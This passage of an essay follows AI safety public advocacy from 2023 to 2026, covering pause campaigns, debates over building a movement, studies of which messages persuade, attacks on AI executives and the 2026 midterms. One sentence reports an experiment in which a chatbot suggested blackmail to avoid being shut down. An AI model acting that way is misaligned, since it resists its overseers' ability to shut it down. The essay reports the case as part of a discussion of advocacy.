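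He asked what would happen if he was right. By 2028 people would have seen AI's benefits and some of its ordinary harms, but nothing close to extinction, and the alarm of 2023 would look silly. But the most dangerous period would just be beginning. Advocates would need the support of politicians and scientists more than ever, and would find it harder to get because people would remember the earlier warnings.

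He didn't think the outreach had been wrong, and accepted that it might prove necessary even this early. He wanted advocates to say plainly that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, and explain that some decisions can't wait. He also wanted them to make friends with researchers in AI ethics, who study present harms such as discrimination. Those researchers might look like they had been right, and they already supported some of the same measures, including outside testing and licensing.

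Commenters replied that AI would keep advancing. If it was still doing new and impressive things in 2033, they argued, people would take the warnings more seriously, and a decade is not very long to wait for a prediction to come true. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument. Another commenter was less sure, because people who use AI every day without harm may conclude that it is safe. Both replies are plausible, and nobody in the exchange had evidence about how opinion would change.

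His assumption about timing has held up less well. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, judged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. If that is right, the long quiet period that Ó hÉigeartaigh feared will never come, and the warnings of 2023 came only about four years before such AI, which is not much time to negotiate a treaty.

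But AI could become that capable in 2027 without causing a catastrophe by 2028, and the public may not distinguish a forecast about abilities from a forecast about disaster. Advocates who name a year have more to lose than those who called for caution in 2023. His advice to admit uncertainty is still good, even if he was wrong about the decade.

### Elmore's case for public advocacy

In the autumn of 2023, Holly Elmore, who had worked in animal advocacy, made the fullest case for going to the public. She distinguished the inside game, in which people seek influence as experts, officials or company staff, from the outside game, in which they pressure institutions from outside. People in AI safety had played almost only the inside game. That made sense while the public dismissed the subject as science fiction, but she thought it no longer did.

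Elmore's model was the campaign against factory farming. The Humane League negotiates welfare reforms with food companies, but it also holds protests, and more radical groups break into farms at night to film the animals. A company has more reason to sign a pledge when the alternative is worse publicity. Elmore expected public pressure to make AI companies readier to let outsiders test their models, and expected politicians to be able to resist the industry's lobbyists if worried voters supported them. Even slow regulation would help. Federal environmental assessments in the United States take 3.4 years on average, and a delay like that would be valuable if AGI was five years away.

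The comparison fits some demands better than others. A food company can give its hens more room and keep selling eggs, but an AI company that stops developing its best models gives up most of what its investors paid for. Public pressure seems more likely to win testing and licensing than a voluntary halt, so a pause would have to come from governments.

Elmore nonetheless wanted campaigners to ask for a pause, meaning a worldwide halt to developing the most advanced models until it is safe to continue. "Align AI" takes too long to explain, and "regulate AI" can mean almost anything. A request for a pause is short, hard to misread in a dangerous way, and doesn't need revising every time a new model comes out. A pause also makes companies prove that their products are safe, instead of making everyone else prove that they are dangerous. She thought it was enforceable because few companies could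 afford to train such models and nearly all of them depended on Nvidia chips.

She cited polls in which 58–61% of American adults supported a pause, and a replication that found 51%. But at least one of the polls asked about a six-month pause, which is a much smaller request than an indefinite worldwide halt.

Elmore had answers to most of the field's reservations:

- **Rude or inexperienced campaigners will discredit everyone.** She replied that radical vegans seem to make it easier for moderate ones to get meetings, and that one group's behaviour reflects less on the others as a movement grows.
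- **A pause is too vague.** She thought campaigners should show what people want a law to achieve and leave the drafting to legislators.
- **It would be better to pause later, with models closer to superintelligence to study.** Nobody knows where that line is, she answered, and winning support could take years.
- **Developers could resume with a dangerous jump.** If people keep finding better ways to train models during a pause, the first large model afterwards might be far more capable than anyone expects. Elmore took this seriously, but expected the extra time for research to outweigh it, and mentioned raising the limit on computing power gradually.

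She worried most about politics. She imagined Donald Trump saying he wanted to pause AI and his opponents turning against the idea overnight. She had no real remedy beyond building a broad coalition, and argued that AI would become political whether or not safety advocates took part. That is probably true, but their taking part may still affect which side supports them.

### MIRI changes course

MIRI had stopped public outreach in 2013 to focus on research. In January 2024 it made policy its first priority, communication its second and research its third. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. In its communications plan that May, MIRI named policymakers and their advisers as its main audience and promised to speak bluntly even if that sounded strange. Yudkowsky and MIRI's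 president, Nate Soares, made the same case to general readers in a 2025 book.

Others in the field also thought it had kept to itself too much. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 experts what mistakes the AI safety community had made. The two most common complaints were that the community relied too heavily on abstract theory, which nine experts mentioned, and that it was too insular, which eight mentioned. The sample was small and informal, and it included Elmore.

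Few of the complaints about insularity concerned the general public. Two of the eight were about poor relations with AI ethics, two about too little contact with universities, two about neglect of the social sciences, and two about jargon. On universities, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly suggests that researchers who built their own institutions may have lost some of academia's strengths while escaping its problems.

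Only three of the experts said the field had underrated public outreach and government. Three thought calling for a pause was a mistake, and one supported it. Four complained that some advocates were too extreme or strange, while David Krueger, an academic, thought the field was too scared to say that AI might take over. So there was a good deal of support for talking to outsiders, but much less for any particular way of doing it.

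Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, releases a video only if it will be the best one on its topic, at least in some respect or for some audience. Others have adapted this standard for less permanent forms, saying that a podcast should be quite good and a talk can be more ordinary. They advise beginners to start with small projects, ask people they trust for honest criticism, and seek larger audiences only if the small projects go well.

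The reasoning is that most people have now heard something about AI risk, so a new video mainly replaces their existing impression with a better or worse one. This approach keeps much of what was sensible in the fidelity model without leaving the conversation to others. It is harder to apply to a protest or an election campaign, where organisers need large numbers of people and can't check what each of them says.

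## Building a mass movement, 2025 and 2026

By 2025 some advocates had set out to organise the public into a movement. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that September. PauseAI, whose American branch Elmore runs, campaigned for a pause, and Stop AI campaigned against superintelligence. A handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he said that a one-day protest puts no pressure on a company and that campaigners have to come every day and be annoying.

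Protest crowds stayed small. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. In March, Trazzi organised a rally called Stop the AI Race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. Transformer put the turnout at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. Elmore had suggested one explanation in 2024, saying that people who really understand AI safety tend not to like protesting.

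Video reached far more people, at least when campaigners paid for someone else's audience. All the videos on the British nonprofit ControlAI's own channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million, and a ControlAI-sponsored episode of the popular science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects of this kind. The Frame Fellowship supports experienced creators for eight weeks, provided that 60% of what they make in that time is about AI's effects on society.

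People who watch a video aren't necessarily persuaded by it, though. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, says he still leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Another creator's video, about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down, did poorly until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder". It then got 10 million views. He had found a basis for the word deep in Anthropic's paper, but people who cared about fidelity had worried about titles being chosen this way.

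### Leicht's case against a movement

In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, urged the field and its funders to stay out of movement-building. He expected a movement to drift away from reducing the risk of catastrophe and to damage the field's existing public sympathy and expert credibility. John Sherman, who runs a video channel about AI risk, accused him of wanting to keep the public out. Leicht replied that he didn't object to people getting involved, only to organisations incubating their involvement as a strategy.

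The drift would begin with policy. Useful requests change as the technology changes. Leicht's example is a movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Its demand would have been unworkable two years later. Experts can revise a proposal, but people who joined a movement for a particular demand may see the revision as a betrayal. The modest requests that policy groups were making in 2025, such as protection for whistleblowers, don't draw large crowds to protests. Leicht's model of a successful single demand was Brexit, which united people with very different complaints but whose supporters could not easily be moved to another issue. A commenter disagreed, saying that much the same coalition had regrouped behind the same leader within a decade. The commenter also said that expanding demands rarely make good policy, which somewhat supports Leicht's argument.

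Felix De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, says PauseAI welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. A demand to stop at whatever level AI has reached does not go out of date as a demand to stop at GPT-4 does. But it makes the movement less useful to anyone negotiating for more limited measures.

Leicht also argues that nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling. Road safety campaigners can track the number of deaths and, when it stops falling, move on from seat belts to car design or speed limits. AI campaigners have no such number, and an apparent victory may not have reduced the risk. For example, a company that stops releasing its most advanced models may keep using them in private.

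Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks AI campaigners can learn from the climate movement, whose many quarrelling groups stay united because they all want to slow and reverse warming. But climate campaigners can measure warming with thermometers. AI campaigners could count laws passed or data centres delayed, but both could increase while AI became more dangerous, so the comparison supports Leicht here.

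He also expected more popular causes to take over the movement, because to attract large numbers it would have to draw on worries about jobs, inequality, the environment and technology companies, which are easier to turn into demands. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, predicted something similar for an alliance with the wider opposition to AI, and said the two sides already disagree about data centres' water use.

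Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, calls this attitude anti-political. He argues that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the groups that take part will decide what the laws contain. AI safety can't match the industry's money, so it needs allies with power of their own. He blames lost jobs, surveillance and data centres on a few unaccountable executives and investors having too much power. Sherman is also mainly worried about extinction, but says campaigners have to "take side roads to get to the destination".

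The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because both sides accept that extinction alone won't bring in enough people. Leicht himself recommends separate organisations for young people, workers or artists, each with its own issue, and praises the youth group Encode for working on child sexual abuse material. It then matters whether laws on these other issues would also reduce the risk of extinction. Limits on data centres might slow the development of dangerous AI, while a law about children's chatbots could pass in full and barely affect it. McCoy's coalition would need to choose its issues with this in mind, which is hard if the people choosing them care most about something other than extinction.

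Leicht's remaining worry about popular support is astroturfing, the practice of passing off an organised campaign as a spontaneous one. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed ban on state AI laws. Leicht thinks they did so because they believed the opposition from populists such as Steve Bannon was genuine. If safety groups had been organising those populists, supporters of the ban could have dismissed them all. Some of his critics answered that votes count regardless of who inspired them. He replied that politicians don't much want the votes of 5,000 activists, and pay attention to the activists only as a sign of what everyone else thinks.

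Opponents have since made the accusation he predicted. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, and the investor Marc Andreessen complains of propaganda funded by dark money. But Leicht also reported that officials were already tracking safety funders in 2025, before there was much of a movement to discredit. The field would have faced this charge even if it had stayed away from the public, though paying creators by the video makes the charge easier to believe.

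### Which messages move people

If a movement must talk about jobs and children as well as extinction, it helps to know whether one subject distracts people from the other. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in which 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw different portrayals of AI's risks. Warnings of catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their main concern.

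This is good evidence against the claim that talk of extinction makes ordinary people forget everything else, but it is not evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists funding, expertise and regulators' attention among the things the experiments leave open, and these are harder to share among causes than worry is.

In *Effective AI Outreach*, a much smaller study, Noah Wilson tested whether a short text can change minds. A hundred people each read one of four texts about AI risk and answered two questions, which took three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 81% said they were more in favour of regulation. A story about humans gradually losing control scored highest, but the differences between the texts could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.18 for concern and 0.40 for regulation).

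Wilson considers it settled that such texts work, but the study's design can't support that. There was no control group. Participants judged straight after reading whether the text had changed their concern, rather than rating their concern before and after. Three of the five answers were degrees of "more" and only one was "less". Twenty of the hundred participants were Wilson's friends and family, and the rest were paid volunteers. Only 2% said they had become less concerned, which is slight evidence that the texts didn't backfire, though people in that position tend to give polite answers.

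Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition. Each of 1,063 Americans completed 15 rounds, picking the most and least compelling of four messages drawn from a set of 18. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last. The method only ranks messages, so even the last could move many people to act. The jobs theme also has a weakness, because people in focus groups who worried about their jobs rarely thought of politics as the answer and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

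In March 2026, Social Change Lab came closer to measuring real behaviour in a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Messages about extinction again did worst at making people willing to act. Messages about environmental harms did best, with those about jobs well behind them. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, though this is a small thing to ask of someone already filling in a survey. Campaigners can't tell from any of these results whether a changed opinion will last until an election, change a vote or bring anyone to a meeting.

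### Radical flanks and violence

The radical flank effect is the help or harm that a movement's most extreme members do to its moderates. Rogers gives the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the protests and the group said they had failed, but Social Change Lab concluded from its research that they drew attention to the issue, after which more moderate groups won changes in policy. Rogers accepts that radicals can also harm moderates, particularly when people turn violent.

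Leicht agrees that radicals often help, but only if the public can clearly tell them apart from the moderates. He doubts that AI safety groups can achieve this separation, because few outsiders know one group from another and many share funders. Elmore's earlier observation that radical vegans help moderate ones get meetings depends on the same condition.

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of a podcast in which he said people should respond to the AI race by marching on the companies' labs to "burn them down". He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want AI shut down.

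In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by an activist who was said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence, and PauseAI already forbade its members to break the law.

Five months later someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house. Transformer reports that police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. They reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public Discord server over a couple of years, and a blog in his name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

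People drew opposite lessons from the attack. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the inflammatory language of "doomers". Leicht had predicted that opponents would use a movement's worst moments this way. Transformer suggested instead that the field had raised the alarm before building anything that could turn people's fear into political action. On that view, anger without organisation is the greater danger, and a movement makes violence less likely by giving angry people something else to do. The article points out that decades of climate warnings have not led to the violence one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people.

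One attack is not enough evidence to choose between these explanations. If the accusations are true, the attacker had read the warnings and had also found a peaceful group to talk to, so either side can cite his case. But posting in an open chat room is not the same as having a role in a campaign, and nobody knows what he would have done without the book or the server. It would take many more cases to learn how often frightened people turn violent with and without a movement to join. The climate comparison draws on a longer history, but climate activists rarely say that a few named companies may kill everyone within years.

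Not all the hostility comes from people who fear extinction. Many Instagram users cheered the attack, while people in AI safety quickly condemned it. Within two days police had also arrested two people, reportedly unconnected to the first suspect, for shooting at Altman's house. Organised campaigners can't control people like these, but they can control how they themselves talk about executives, and Sherman's podcast remark is a good example of what to leave out.

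### The 2026 midterms

Cautious people had long expected public campaigning to cause a political backlash. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* argues that governments handle some risks well, such as asteroids and biological weapons, because officials deal with them quietly. If the public split into camps for and against AI safety, one party would become much harder to work with. De Simone shares this fear and says PauseAI US must do whatever it takes to keep the issue from becoming partisan, as climate change did in American politics.

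The industry gave politicians a reason to stay quiet. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put $100 million behind Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. The network planned to support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose those it thought were holding AI back. Groups in favour of regulation set up their own super PACs. By June 2026 they had spent nearly $28 million, compared with the industry's $22 million, and Fortune (2026) judged that AI companies were getting very little in return.

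The November elections went badly for the industry. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, compares the three main groups of spenders:

| Network | Main backers | Results in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, and Brockman | Lost all three competitive races it chose |
| Public First | Anthropic | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
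| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Every candidate they opposed lost |

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only one of Leading the Future's races as competitive, the Senate race in South Carolina, which the group lost. He writes that the safety groups "won big". Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, quotes Public First calling the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

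Party affiliation explains most of these results better than AI does. Democrats flipped more than 40 seats in the House, and nine of the ten candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed were Republicans. In Florida's 25th district, where the usual sides were reversed, Leading the Future backed the Democrat, who won, and Public First backed the Republican.

Hashim concludes that AI did not decide people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, calls AI a newly prominent issue but only one of many factors. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor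 in their vote. These accounts can all be true, since a voter can care a great deal about data centres and still vote for the party they would have chosen anyway.

The ballot measures are clearer evidence, because voters weren't also choosing between candidates. They voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states. Hashim reports a warning from Goldman Sachs that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. Local opponents of data centres may therefore slow AI down more than everyone who has marched for a pause. This supports McCoy's position, though Leicht could answer that these voters were never part of a safety movement and didn't need one.

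Voters did not visibly punish candidates for wanting rules on AI, and politicians have less reason to fear the industry's money than they did a year ago. But the elections were a poor test of whether warnings about extinction cause a backlash, because candidates of both parties campaigned on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale.

The results may also have made a partisan split more likely, because Public First had tried to win allies in both parties and most of its Republicans lost. Hashim is more hopeful and expects the defeat to make the remaining Republicans more willing to defy President Trump. Democrats will hold 55 or 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, so a strong AI law would still need four or five Republicans and then, probably, Trump's signature.
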